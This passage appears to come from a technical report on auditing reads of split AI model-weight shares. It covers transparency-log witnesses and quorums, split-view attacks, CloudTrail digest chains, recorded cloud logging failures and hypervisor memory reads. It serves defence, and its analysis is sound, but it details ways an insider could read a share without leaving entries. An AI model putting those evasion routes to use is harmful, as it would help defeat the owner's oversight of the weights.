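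Hicks's survey of transparency logs, *SoK* (2023), traces the design of these trees to Crosby and Wallach. It also reports that Chase and Meiklejohn showed nobody can make an honest Certificate Transparency log look dishonest. This matters to both A and the owner. Only A can sign A's checkpoints, so the owner cannot fabricate evidence against A, and A cannot credibly claim that the owner did.

But A can pass every check so far by keeping two logs and showing them to different readers, which is called a split view. Suppose the capture point is honest and requires an inclusion proof for each entry it submits. On 11 June the log server puts the "backup" entry in the first log and returns a valid proof. It then starts a second log for the owner, in which entry 3 names the inference service. By 30 June the first log has the top hash 96 and the second has 30. Both logs have only grown, and every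 proof that either reader requests is correct.

Anyone who holds both checkpoints can prove that A cheated, because A has signed two different top hashes for size seven. *tlog checkpoint*, the checkpoint format specification, forbids a log from signing a checkpoint inconsistent with an earlier one. However, both checkpoints may never reach the same person. Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients pass their checkpoints on to several auditors, or that the logger publish each checkpoint where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper. The capture point on A's share server may be able to reach the owner only through A's network.

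Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* calls a log without protection against split views "just a complicated signature algorithm". An owner who is the log's only reader and keeps every checkpoint doesn't need this protection. It matters once others rely on the log, such as operator B, a regulator, or a court deciding what A's log contained in June.

### The witness protocol

A witness is an outside party that keeps the last checkpoint it signed for each log and signs a new one only if the log has grown by additions alone. Its signature is called a cosignature because it goes next to the log's own. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, published by the open cryptography specification project C2SP, defines the exchange between log and witness. If a witness last signed A's log at size four, with the top hash 64, the exchange on 30 June would go as follows.

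1. A's log server sends the witness the old size (4), the consistency proof (72) and the new checkpoint, which contains the log's name, the size 7, the top hash 96 and A's signature.
2. The witness checks the signature with the public key it holds for A's log. It refuses logs it does not know and signatures that do not match.
3. The witness compares the old size with its own record. If its record were at size five, it would refuse and reply with 5, so that an honest log server could send the right proof.
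4. The witness combines 64 with 72 and gets 96, so the proof is correct.
5. The witness replaces its record with size 7 and top hash 96.
6. The witness signs the checkpoint together with the current time and returns the cosignature.

If A sent the false log with top hash 30, the witness would refuse it at the fourth step, because no proof connects 64 to 30. It would also refuse a log that had shrunk, or a second seven-entry log with a different top hash. The witness may keep a rejected request, since A's signature on it could be evidence of cheating.

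The witness must perform the third and fifth steps as a single operation. Suppose A sends two requests at once, one for size seven and one for size nine, and the witness checks both against its record of size four. It stores size nine and signs, then stores size seven and signs. Its record is back at seven, so A can give it different versions of entries 8 and 9. The specification therefore requires the witness to save each checkpoint before it replies and to process no other request between the two steps.

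Niels Möller, who works on Sigsum, a log system for signatures, interprets a timestamped cosignature to mean that the witness has seen this tree, that it had seen no newer one from this log at the stated time, and that the tree contains every entry it has ever cosigned for the log. He thinks it is confusing to add that the log as a whole is append-only, because the witness can only vouch for the trees it has seen. He pointed out in an earlier message (2022) that a single cosignature might be the witness's first, in which case the witness claims nothing about the log's history.

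### How many witnesses

An owner who relies on one witness has a problem if A bribes it. The owner can instead name n witnesses and accept a checkpoint only if k of them have cosigned it. This is a quorum. To keep up a split view, A needs k cosignatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints. An honest witness signs only one of the two, but a dishonest one will sign both. Any two groups of k witnesses out of n have at least 2k − n members in common. The split fails if this overlap is larger than the number of dishonest witnesses, f:

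2k − n > f

If a checkpoint needs cosignatures from three of five witnesses and two are dishonest, every accepted checkpoint has at least one honest cosignature, but A can still get two conflicting logs accepted. From 11 June, A can send the genuine log to one honest witness and the false log to another, while the two dishonest witnesses sign both. Each log then has three cosignatures. The formula gives 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, which is less than 2. Even one dishonest witness would be enough for A, because the four honest ones could be divided into two pairs, each signing a different log.

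The same three-of-five quorum protects the owner against a rewrite that A thinks of later, but not against a split that A planned before the theft. If all five witnesses cosigned the genuine log throughout June and A tries to replace entry 3 in July, the three honest witnesses refuse, so the false log gets only two cosignatures.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses it withstands | Witnesses that can be offline |
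|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |

The middle column shows how many dishonest witnesses could cooperate in a split view and A would still fail. For a share log, the owner should probably choose a strict rule such as four of five. If two witnesses go offline, the log can't issue a valid checkpoint until one returns, but the servers can keep answering queries.

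The capture point and the owner can also use different thresholds. Valsorda describes a client that accepts three cosignatures out of ten, which means log readers must collect eight. Three plus eight is one more than ten, so the two groups always share a witness. That witness must be honest, so each dishonest witness raises the required total by one. In the example with two dishonest witnesses out of five, a capture point that accepts three cosignatures is safe only if the owner insists on all five.

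Valsorda's keyserver, a public directory of encryption keys, requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses. The witnesses belong to a Google team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, which is Valsorda's company and also runs the keyserver. By the formula, one witness colluding with the log is enough to defeat the protection, although Valsorda writes that it takes a quorum. Geomys could cheat by having its own witness sign two versions of the log and showing one to Google's witness and the other to Mullvad's. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but A should not supply any of the witnesses for its own log.

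The capture point and the owner must also choose their witnesses from the same list. Möller noted that if they trust entirely separate groups, the log's operator can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing. He suggested keeping each witness anonymous until the operator has committed to a checkpoint, so that the operator cannot choose a version to suit the witness. The C2SP protocol doesn't provide this anonymity, because the log contacts the witnesses and its operator can tell which one is being contacted.

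### Witnessing a confidential log

A may not want to publish its account names, restart times and maintenance work. The witness doesn't need them, since in the exchange on 30 June it received only sizes, hashes and a signature. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)* explains that witnesses ignore the contents of a log's entries, so one witness can serve almost any kind of log. A can therefore use public witnesses for a private log and send the entries only to the owner.

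The hashes can still reveal entries to a witness. A consistency proof sometimes contains the hash of a single entry, as the proof from size three to size seven does. Entries in an access log are easy to guess because there are only a few accounts and a few plausible times, so a witness could hash each possible entry until one matched. Valsorda had the same problem with the email addresses in his directory and solved it with a hash that only the server can compute. More simply, the capture point for A's log can add a random number to each entry before hashing it, and A can send these numbers to the owner with the entries. The witness would still learn how many entries the log has and when it grows.

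Someone has to read the entries, because a witness's cosignature is just as valid on a log of suspicious reads as on any other. Transparency.dev compares an unread log to unwatched shop security cameras, which may help solve a theft but won't stop one. It also warns that log entries can be false. A website's owner can check a certificate log against the certificates it requested, but a share's owner has no such record of whether A's server really restarted on 23 June, so it needs a second source. Operator B could be one, because its server would lose contact with A's during a restart.

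### A log that goes silent

A cosigned checkpoint stays valid forever. If A stops the log on 11 June, or keeps giving the owner the checkpoint from 9 June, every proof is still correct. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes this attack and notes that nobody can prove misbehaviour afterwards, because neither the log nor the witness has signed anything false. It proposes timestamps that the witnesses check roughly, so that readers can reject a checkpoint that is too old. The acceptable age depends on the log. Some logs issue a checkpoint every six hours even if nothing has changed, while a year-old checkpoint may be fine for a log that grows very slowly. Without further measures, a share server's log would grow slowly too, and a long silence would look normal.

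Under the current specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, each cosignature includes a timestamp, defined as the time at which this was the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for the log. The time comes from the witness's clock, which A does not control. A log that has not grown can get a new timestamp by submitting the same checkpoint again, and Valsorda's keyserver publishes a checkpoint once a day for this reason. The reader still has to check the date. Valsorda's first version left out this check, which took 15 lines of code to add, so his server could have hidden entries from readers by giving them an old checkpoint.

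A fresh timestamp on an unchanged log shows that the log server is running, but the capture point may have stopped. The capture point should therefore submit an empty entry every minute, the same signal that the server earlier sent straight to the owner. Suppose the log server requests cosignatures every five minutes. At 03:35 a witness signs a log of 10,005 entries, and its next cosignature is at 04:20, for 10,006 entries. The owner can see that about 44 entries are missing from those 45 minutes. A cannot hide the gap later by inventing entries dated 03:36 to 04:19, because they would be absent from every checkpoint that a witness signed before 04:20.

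The empty entries also date the real ones. If an entry records that "backup" opened the share at 03:40, it should first appear in a checkpoint from about that time, and an entry that appears days late needs an explanation. The empty entries add 525,600 entries a year, which a tree of 20 levels can hold. They make it harder for a witness to work out when the server restarted, since the log grows steadily whatever happens.

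Copying the share takes more than 13 minutes, so if a thief switches off the capture point while copying, the log will be missing at least a dozen empty entries. Empty entries therefore catch crashes and crude attempts to stop the logging, but a thief who has root, or an operator acting as an institution, can let them continue and suppress only the entries about the share. A restart also causes a gap, so a careful thief would copy the share during one, perhaps by starting the machine from another disk. The owner should compare the length of each gap with the usual restart time.

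### Witness networks and standards in 2026

Public witnesses are available today, but most are not yet meant for serious use. The first large attempt, OmniWitness, monitored logs such as those for Go software packages and Android releases. Transparency.dev reports that keeping the participants' software and lists of logs up to date was difficult. OmniWitness's successor runs on dedicated open-source hardware, and custodians around the world hold 15 of the devices. One Google team is responsible for all 15, so in the quorum formula they are closer to one witness than to 15.

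The Witness Network, a newer project, keeps a shared list of logs that its member witnesses add automatically. Valsorda got his keyserver onto the list by submitting a few lines with its public key, a contact address and an expected load of 1,440 requests a day, the same number a share log would need to request a cosignature every minute. When the witness operators last described their services, between March and June 2026, Google had witnesses for development and staging (the last trial before full service) and was still preparing its production witness. *Certificate Transparency*, from the Swiss network operator IPng, also lists a production witness under construction. IPng had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs, so capacity does not seem to be the obstacle. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that users may well encounter bugs and that no alarm will wake anyone if the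 witness fails.

For a contract between an owner and two operators, these services are useful for testing, but the owner would do better to pay a few organisations to run witnesses with guaranteed availability. The software is open source, and each witness has to store only one checkpoint per log.

The C2SP specifications are also unfinished. The witness protocol doesn't yet define how readers of a log obtain the larger set of cosignatures they need when clients accept a small quorum. An owner can get around this by requiring A to send every cosignature. Both specifications now recommend ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme that should withstand quantum computers. Its signatures take 2,420 bytes each, compared with 64 for the older scheme, so five cosignatures take about 12 kilobytes per checkpoint.

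*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a general system for logging signed statements about products, mainly software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 9943 in March 2026. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check offline. The statement can be encrypted, or it can contain only the hash of a confidential document.

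Operator A could be the issuer and register each read of the share as a statement, which would take each entry out of A's control as soon as it arrived. The architecture covers supply chains, but its message format does not depend on the subject of the statement. The architecture requires the service to show everyone the same log but does not specify how. It lists trusted hardware, agreement among several machines and cryptographic evidence as options. A service can therefore follow the standard without having any witnesses, so an owner would have to ask whether it has them.

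A service whose signing key has been stolen is allowed to roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. This is sensible for software releases but needs care in a log meant to expose its operator, because a service that sided with A could falsely claim a theft to drop an awkward entry. An outside witness would refuse the shorter log under the old name, so the service would have to start under a new name, and the owner would notice.

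*CLL* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in August, is closer to the share server's situation. The operator keeps and signs its own log, and an outside witness receives the checkpoints and either stores or countersigns them. Anyone can submit such a draft, and most never become standards. Birkholz and colleagues' design is preferable if the owner fears that A will destroy its log, because it stores the entries elsewhere. If A refuses to let the entries leave its premises, *CLL* still commits A to their contents.

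### Where the comparison with certificates fails

Certificate Transparency works because an impostor has to show his certificate to a browser, and the browser can refuse one that is not in a log. Laurie and colleagues' goal is for browsers to refuse all unlogged certificates, so that certificate authorities have to log everything they issue. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at companies including Google, Apple and Cloudflare, goes further and builds the logging into the certificate itself. Similarly, the program that looks up a key on Valsorda's keyserver rejects an answer without an inclusion proof.

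Browsers can force a certificate authority to log every certificate by rejecting unlogged ones. Nothing similar forces A to log every read, because a thief who has read a share doesn't have to show it to anyone. An unlogged read is as useful to him as a logged one, and it is safer.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has the same limit. An issuer can register false statements, or register some statements and withhold others. They recommend that people accept a statement only if it has a receipt from a service they trust. That protects the buyer of a software package, who can refuse to install it, but it doesn't protect the model owner, who has nothing to refuse.

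If A's management copies the share by a route that the capture point does not cover, five honest witnesses will still correctly cosign the log on time, because they vouch only that existing entries have not been changed or removed. To enforce logging as browsers do, the owner would have to make the share unreadable until the log has an entry for the read, for example by having a separate service hold the decryption key.

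## Cloud audit trails as a record of share reads

Nobody can make operator A log every read if A runs its own storage. If A rents the storage from a cloud provider, the provider's software carries out each read and can record it where A cannot interfere. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps such a record with its CloudTrail service.

Suppose A stores its share in S3, AWS's storage service. S3 keeps files, called objects, in named containers called buckets. To read the share, a program sends S3 a `GetObject` request naming the bucket and the object. The inference service, the backup account and a thief with a stolen password all send the same request. S3 is now the capture point, and a thief with root on A's server cannot change it.

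### What is off by default

CloudTrail classifies creating or deleting a bucket as a management event, because it changes a resource, and reading an object as a data event, because it accesses the object's contents.

Every AWS account comes with a free history of management events. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes it as an immutable record of the past 90 days, which the account's own settings do not affect. The history leaves out data events, so it never includes reads of the share. To record reads, A has to create a trail, a configuration that delivers events to a bucket A chooses, and then add S3 objects to the trail. AWS's *Logging data events* states that trails do not log data events by default and AWS charges extra for them.

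The charge for logging reads on a share server is too small to be an obstacle. If the inference service downloads its 8 terabytes in 8-megabyte pieces, each restart makes a million requests. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* lists a price of $0.10 per 100,000 data events, so logging every request from a restart costs one dollar.

A can also limit a trail to certain buckets, to objects whose names start with a given prefix, or to reads or writes only. One of AWS's examples records only writes to objects under a single prefix. If A set up the share's trail that way, it would record the share's upload but no later reads. An owner who hears that "CloudTrail is on" should therefore ask to see the trail's settings. Later changes to those settings are management events, so they appear in the 90-day history even if A stops the trail, but the owner has to check that history at least every 90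 days to catch them.

### What an entry contains

An earlier section listed what an auditor needs to know about each read. The table compares that list with the fields in AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

| What the auditor needs | CloudTrail field | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `userIdentity` | Names the credentials, not the person who used them |
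| Process | `userAgent`, `sourceIPAddress` | The requesting program supplies its own description |
| Share | `requestParameters` | Gives the bucket and object name, so a copy under another name looks like a different file |
| Amount read | `additionalEventData` | Present only for some operations |
| Time | `eventTime` | When the request finished, by AWS's clock |
| Sequence number | none | Each event has a unique identifier, but the identifiers do not count upwards |

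The identity field is more detailed than a Linux log's. If an engineer at A temporarily takes on the inference service's role (its set of permissions), the entry records the session as well as the role, and can show whether the engineer signed in with a second factor. The timestamps come from AWS's clock, which A cannot set back.

One weakness of CloudTrail is that its events have no sequence number. If it loses the event for a share read, the remaining entries look the same as if the read had never happened.

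CloudTrail usually delivers entries within about five minutes, but AWS does not guarantee this. A late event carries an extra field, `addendum`, that gives the reason for the delay. One possible reason is that the service reporting the event had an outage and could not log to CloudTrail, which AWS calls "exceptionally rare". The field helps an auditor tell a late entry from one that someone invented afterwards, but it does not reveal events that never arrive.

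An auditor should also search for every operation on the share. AWS's guide gives sample queries for `GetObject`, `PutObject` and `DeleteObject` and advises readers to add others as needed. S3 can copy an object to another bucket on request, without any program downloading it, and a search for `GetObject` alone could miss the copy.

This applies only while the share is an object in S3. If A's server keeps the share on an attached virtual disk, programs read it through the server's own kernel and CloudTrail doesn't record the reads. Reads of a disk snapshot through AWS's interface are data events, so CloudTrail doesn't log them by default either. Many servers will download the share from S3 once and then load it from disk, so the operator needs both CloudTrail and a log of reads on the server itself.

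### How the digest chain works

CloudTrail delivers its entries as files to a bucket that A controls, so A's staff could edit them. For instance, they could change the entry from the earlier example, which shows that the account "backup" fetched the share at 03:40 on 11 June. AWS offers optional log file validation to detect such edits.

1. CloudTrail puts the event in a log file, delivers the file to A's log bucket at about 03:45 and computes the file's SHA-256 hash. (SHA-256 is a standard hash function.)
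2. Just after 04:00, CloudTrail creates a digest file. It lists every log file delivered in the past hour with its hash, and it includes the hash and signature of the 03:00 digest.
3. CloudTrail joins four items into one string: the digest's end time, its location, its hash and the previous digest's signature.
4. AWS signs the string with a private key and attaches the signature to the digest file.
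5. The 05:00 digest includes the 04:00 signature, and so on every hour.

To check the log, the owner starts with the newest digest and confirms that it is stored at the location recorded in it. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes the rest. The owner fetches AWS's public key for that Region (AWS's term for a geographic group of data centres) and period, rebuilds the string that was signed and checks the signature. The owner then hashes each listed log file, compares the results with the hashes in the digest and moves back to the previous digest. This is a hash chain of the older kind, without the short proofs of a Merkle tree, so checking a year of logs means going through 8,760 hourly digests.

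Suppose an administrator at A changes "backup" to the inference service in the 03:45 log file. The file's hash no longer matches the one in the digest. He can put the new hash in the digest, but then AWS's signature on the digest is invalid, and he cannot produce a new one. If he deletes the log file, the digest still lists it. If he deletes the digest as well, the next digest still refers to the deleted one.

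This is clearly better than using a key that A's server holds and erases, because AWS's private key is never on A's server. The owner should still get the public keys from AWS, since A could supply keys it made itself. The newest digest's signature is stored in the file's metadata, so an owner who downloads only the file's contents cannot verify that digest until the next one arrives.

A can break the chain by turning validation off. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, CloudTrail creates no digests for log files delivered while validation is off, and it does not fill them in later. When A turns validation on again, CloudTrail creates a starting digest, whose fields for the previous digest are blank. A starting digest in the middle of the year therefore means that someone interrupted the chain. A mistake in the log bucket's permissions can also delay digests, making the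 chain look broken until CloudTrail delivers them.

The owner can detect a wholesale deletion by saving one recent signature each day. Each signature covers the one before it, so saving a few hundred bytes a day is enough to expose later changes to any of the history up to that point. The saved signatures would also reveal whether AWS had signed a second version of the chain, which CloudTrail has no outside witnesses to catch.

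### Unchanged after delivery

According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, validation determines whether a log file "was modified, deleted, or unchanged after CloudTrail delivered it". It does not detect problems that occur before delivery. If A never turned on data events, S3 failed to report a read, or CloudTrail lost the event on the way, every hash and signature is still correct.

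CloudTrail issues a digest every hour even when there was no activity, in which case the digest lists no log files. A trail that records only activity on the share will produce mostly empty digests, because the server loads the share perhaps once a week. AWS suggests using an empty digest to show that CloudTrail delivered no log files in that hour. This does not establish that nobody read the share, because the digest would also be empty if the trail had not been recording reads.

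The owner can test part of the logging path. A adds a tiny test object next to the share, and the owner's program reads it once a minute. Each read should produce a `GetObject` entry. A year of reads produces 525,600 events, which cost about 53 cents to log. If the entries stop for 40 minutes, either the trail's settings changed or the logging failed, and the owner knows which 40 minutes to ask about. The test covers only ordinary S3 requests, so it cannot show whether AWS engineers could read the share by another route.

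The size of a share also makes random log loss unlikely to hide the theft of a whole share. If CloudTrail dropped one event in ten at random, a thief who downloaded the share in a million pieces would still leave about 900,000 entries. A failure that stops logging on one route completely, or on every route for an hour, could hide the theft.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google's and Microsoft's clouds also log changes to resources separately from reads of their contents, and both leave read logging off until the customer turns it on.

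| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of reads from storage | S3 data events | Data Access audit logs | Storage resource logs |
| On by default | No | No, for storage | No |
| How long reads stay on record | As long as the customer keeps the files | 30 days unless the customer extends it | Depends on where the customer sends them |
| How long changes stay on record without extra setup | 90 days | 400 days | 90 days |
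| Access by the provider's staff | No separate type of event | Access Transparency | Customer Lockbox |

Providers revise these terms, so the owner should write the retention period and the read-logging setting into the contract with each operator. Google's 30-day retention would be far too short, because an attacker can steal the two shares months apart. The read records should last at least until the owner has re-split the weights and both operators have erased the old shares.

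The last row of the table matters most for the owner, because a provider's employees are a new group of possible thieves. If an organisation enables Access Transparency, it gets a log entry when Google's staff access its content, along with a reason such as a support request. Customer Lockbox lets a customer refuse a Microsoft engineer's request to see its data before the engineer gets access. Lockbox doesn't apply in some emergencies or when Microsoft answers a legal demand, and Access Transparency doesn't log some kinds of access, including access that the law forbids Google to disclose.

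Refusing a request to access a share is more useful than reading about the access afterwards, because nobody can take back a copied share. The two services would work best together, but each is available only from its own provider. Both depend on the engineer using the provider's approved tools. They protect well against a curious or bribed engineer but poorly against a provider that has decided to take the share, because the provider writes the log entries and sends the access requests.

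CloudTrail marks events that come from AWS's own services, usually with the source address "AWS Internal". But none of the five event types that AWS lists is specifically for access by AWS employees.

### Failures on record

Providers' logs have failed several times in recent years without anyone attacking the log itself.

The best-documented case is an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, in May and June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed Microsoft, the State Department and other organisations for its official US inquiry, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A group that the Board links to China read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

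The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. The department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", on a log that records access to individual mail items. The log came only with a premium licence, which the department had paid for, so customers without one could not have set up the same alert. The alert had given false alarms before, and this activity also looked as if it might be normal, but the staff investigated anyway. An owner watching for extra loads of a share will likewise have to decide whether to investigate each time a server restarts unexpectedly.

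The logs also went back only 30 days. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun before the period the logs covered. Microsoft began offering the enhanced logs free in July 2023 after criticism from lawmakers, according to CIO Dive. The Board recommended that all cloud providers include a minimum level of audit logging by default at no extra charge. AWS's data events are still off by default and cost extra. At a dollar per load, the price matters less than the risk that nobody turns them on.

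Microsoft lost log data in September 2024. The problem began at 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. While fixing another problem in its log collection, Microsoft triggered a bug in its internal monitoring agent, the program that uploads log data, and some agents stopped working properly. Microsoft noticed on 5 September and took about two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, restarting the agents periodically. It could not recover some of the data.

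The article opens by reporting "several weeks" of lost logs. The customer notice that Business Insider quotes gives a narrower period, 2 to 19 September, and Microsoft described the data as partially incomplete rather than missing. Microsoft vice president John Sheehan confirmed to Cybersecurity Dive that the company had rolled back a service change and told all affected customers. Microsoft found no link to an attack.

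The affected logs included sign-in records from Entra, Microsoft's login service, and logs that customers route through Azure Monitor, which also delivers Azure's storage logs to customers. If A had kept its share on Azure that month, some reads could have gone unrecorded, and nobody could have detected the gap from the surviving entries. The loss may also have been concentrated in the agents that failed, so the reassuring calculation for random loss would not necessarily apply.

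The 2025 case concerned Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, which can open a company's files and summarise them for a user. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, by an employee of the security-training company Pistachio, reports that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without an audit entry for the access. The employee found the flaw on 4 July while testing his own product. By his account, Microsoft rated it "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told him it had no plans to inform customers. He later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

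heise online's *AI assistant*, an independent press report, names the finder as Zack Korman and agrees on the main facts. It differs in one detail, describing the result as an empty log entry where Korman describes an empty log. Its claim that Microsoft knew for months holds only if the count starts from Bargury's disclosure, since Korman's report came about six weeks before the fix. Microsoft's reasons are known mainly from Korman's account of their exchanges.

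The Copilot logging failure matters here even though nobody will ask an assistant to read a share, which is 8 terabytes of random numbers. Copilot was a new service that read files on a user's behalf, and its reads were logged incorrectly, although reads through the older route were logged correctly. Providers constantly add such services, and each one that can open a stored object is another capture point that someone has to build correctly.

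Logs of administrative changes can fail in the same way. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not record certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October, but the researchers later found that two of the four affected events were again being logged inconsistently, and this was still happening when they published in March 2026. iTnews' *AWS had a dangerous undocumented API* reports that researchers also found AWS calls that left no CloudTrail record, a gap AWS has fixed.

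Outsiders or customers noticed most of these failures, but Microsoft found the 2024 bug itself. No one altered a log in any of them, so a digest chain would have passed every check.

### When both operators rent from one provider

Operators A and B have practical reasons to choose the same provider. Their servers exchange a lot of data, which moves faster within one data centre, and providers tend to charge for data that leaves their network.

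If operators A and B both store their shares with AWS, and AWS can read them, AWS could combine the shares without either operator doing anything wrong. The non-collusion assumption would have to cover AWS as well as the two operators.

The 2023 intrusion is the nearest real example. The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. The key was intended for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open business accounts too. The Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The group did not need a password from any of the 22 organisations. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, but still did not know when the Board published its review. A thief with an equivalent key from a storage provider could open both A's bucket and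 B's bucket.

Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of breaking into a given provider deeply enough to read any customer's data. If A and B use separate providers and the break-ins are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 if they use the same provider. The true figures are unknown, and break-ins are probably not independent because one skilled group may target both companies, but the gap would remain large. Using separate providers may also give the owner time to re-split the weights after the first break-in.

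Sharing a provider also weakens the evidence. The owner would normally check A's restarts against B's log, but if one logging system produces both records, one bug can remove the same hours from each. AWS signs digests with a private key unique to the Region, apparently the same one for all customers there, so someone who stole that key could forge both operators' digests. AWS seems to change its keys often, since each key in its sample data is valid for 30 days, whereas the stolen Microsoft key still worked seven years after its creation.

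In the Exchange case, the forged credentials went through the ordinary mail interface, so the State Department's log recorded the access. A thief who used a stolen provider key to send normal `GetObject` requests would also leave entries, though they might attribute the reads to the inference service. The owner could still notice that the share had been read twice when the server restarted once. An extra read in both operators' logs within the same few hours would be the strongest warning the owner could get from this kind of record.

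The owner's contracts should require separate providers for the underlying infrastructure and staff login as well as the buckets. A small hosting company may itself rent from AWS. A and B may store their shares with different companies but let their staff sign in through the same login service, such as Entra, and then one stolen key could again open both. Encrypting the shares before upload with keys the provider doesn't hold protects them in storage, but not once a rented server has decrypted its share to answer queries, because the provider controls the hardware and software beneath that server.

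## What administrators and hypervisors can read without an entry

The inference service runs on an operating system, which often runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor runs on the hardware. A log written in one of these layers covers only the reads that pass through that layer, so anyone who controls a lower layer can read the share without creating an entry in that log. The owner therefore needs to know who controls each layer of A's server.

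### Five levels of privilege

| Role | What it can read | Capture points that depend on its good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Inference service's account | The share, which it has to load | The application's own log |
| Root on the server | Every file and every program's memory | The application's log and the kernel's log |
| Virtualisation administrator | The memory and virtual disks of every virtual machine on the host | Both of those, and the hypervisor's log |
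| Cloud provider | Whatever its hypervisors and storage hold unencrypted | All of those, and the storage service's trail |
| Person at the machine | The disks and, with special equipment, the memory | Every log written on that machine |

The inference service's account has the least power. Someone who controls it can send the share out of the service's memory, and the kernel may log the network connection, but they cannot change the kernel's log. Root can change the log, and can also add code to the kernel that reads the share from the service's memory without making any logged system calls. Forward integrity protects only the entries that the server wrote before root did this.

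An owner can easily overlook the virtualisation administrator, who may have no account on the share server and so may be missing from a list of people who can log in to it. He manages A's hypervisors, usually through a central management server. He can read the share server's memory, and he can clone its virtual disk, as intruders did in the BRICKSTORM campaign reported in 2025. If A rents its servers, the cloud provider takes over this role and also writes the record of reads from storage.

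A person at the machine, such as a data-centre technician, can take out a disk or attach a device. Disk encryption protects the share if someone steals the disk. Beyond that, the evidence of physical access is door records and camera footage, which the building's owner keeps. AWS's page *Nitro System security in context* describes strict control of physical access at the perimeter and at building entry, but AWS runs those controls itself.

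### Gaps and silence

If someone with root on A's server stops the logger at 03:36, the empty entries stop too. The owner sees the gap and can split the weights again, even without knowing what happened.

Suppose the virtualisation administrator copies the server's memory at 03:40. The logger keeps running, the empty entries arrive on time, and the witnesses cosign every checkpoint. The log is identical to one from a night when nobody touched the share, so the owner has no reason to act.

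The owner can limit the damage by re-splitting the weights on a fixed schedule, such as every month, regardless of what the logs contain. If both operators erase their old shares, a thief who reads A's share in June without leaving a log entry has to get B's share before the end of June. Re-splitting does not stop A and B from pooling their shares from the same month.

The owner can also ask A to put a capture point on the silent route. Settings often determine whether one exists. Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) describes the logs of VMware's virtualisation software, which consists of a hypervisor, ESXi, and a management server, vCenter. vCenter records administrative actions by default. ESXi also keeps ordinary logs by default, but loses them when the host restarts unless A has set up permanent storage or forwarding. ESXi's audit records, the most detailed source, are off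 by default.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, compares the two ESXi logs with an example in which an intruder logs in to a host, tries to run malware and switches off a security setting. The ordinary log shows only the commands the intruder typed. The audit records also show the address the intruder came from, that the malware failed, and that the setting change succeeded. An owner whose operators use VMware should ask for the audit records. These records cover what someone does on the host, but they may not show which parts of a virtual machine's memory a program read.

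### How a hypervisor reads memory

The hypervisor gives the software in a virtual machine, called the guest, pieces of the real machine's memory and keeps a table that maps the guest's memory addresses to them. Suppose the guest has put part of the share in its page 5, and the table maps that page to page 912 of the real machine. When the inference service reads page 5, the processor consults the table and fetches page 912. The hypervisor can also read page 912 directly, without involving the guest's kernel, so the kernel's log has no entry for that read.

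Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, proposed using a hypervisor's access to its guests to catch intruders. A monitoring tool inside a server can observe it in detail but can be compromised along with it, while a tool on the network is safer but can observe little of what happens inside the server. They moved the tool into a separate virtual machine, from which it could inspect the guest's processor, memory and devices through the hypervisor, a technique they called virtual machine introspection. If the tool crashes, the hypervisor can pause the guest until the tool restarts, whereas a server usually keeps running when its own monitoring tool fails.

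Introspection has many legitimate uses, but a thief would also value the qualities that make it useful. *Cloud Forensics* (2013) describes it as a way to investigate a running machine without changing it. *A next-generation platform for Cyber Range-as-a-Service* (2021) proposes using it to monitor the participants in security exercises "silently". *TPMSpy* (2026) explains that, without any change to the guest's software, a hypervisor can observe everything the guest exchanges with its virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that records which programs a computer started.

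Introspection could also improve A's log. The guest's requests to its virtual disk pass through the hypervisor, so the hypervisor can record every read of the share from that disk, even if a thief has root on the guest and has stopped its logger. This fixes the main weakness of a kernel log, but the record then depends on the virtualisation administrator.

The hypervisor reads the guest's memory as bytes, not as files or programs. To interpret those bytes, Garfinkel and Rosenblum's tool needed information about how the guest's operating system arranges its memory. A thief has an easier task, because he can copy all of the memory and look for the share later on his own machine.

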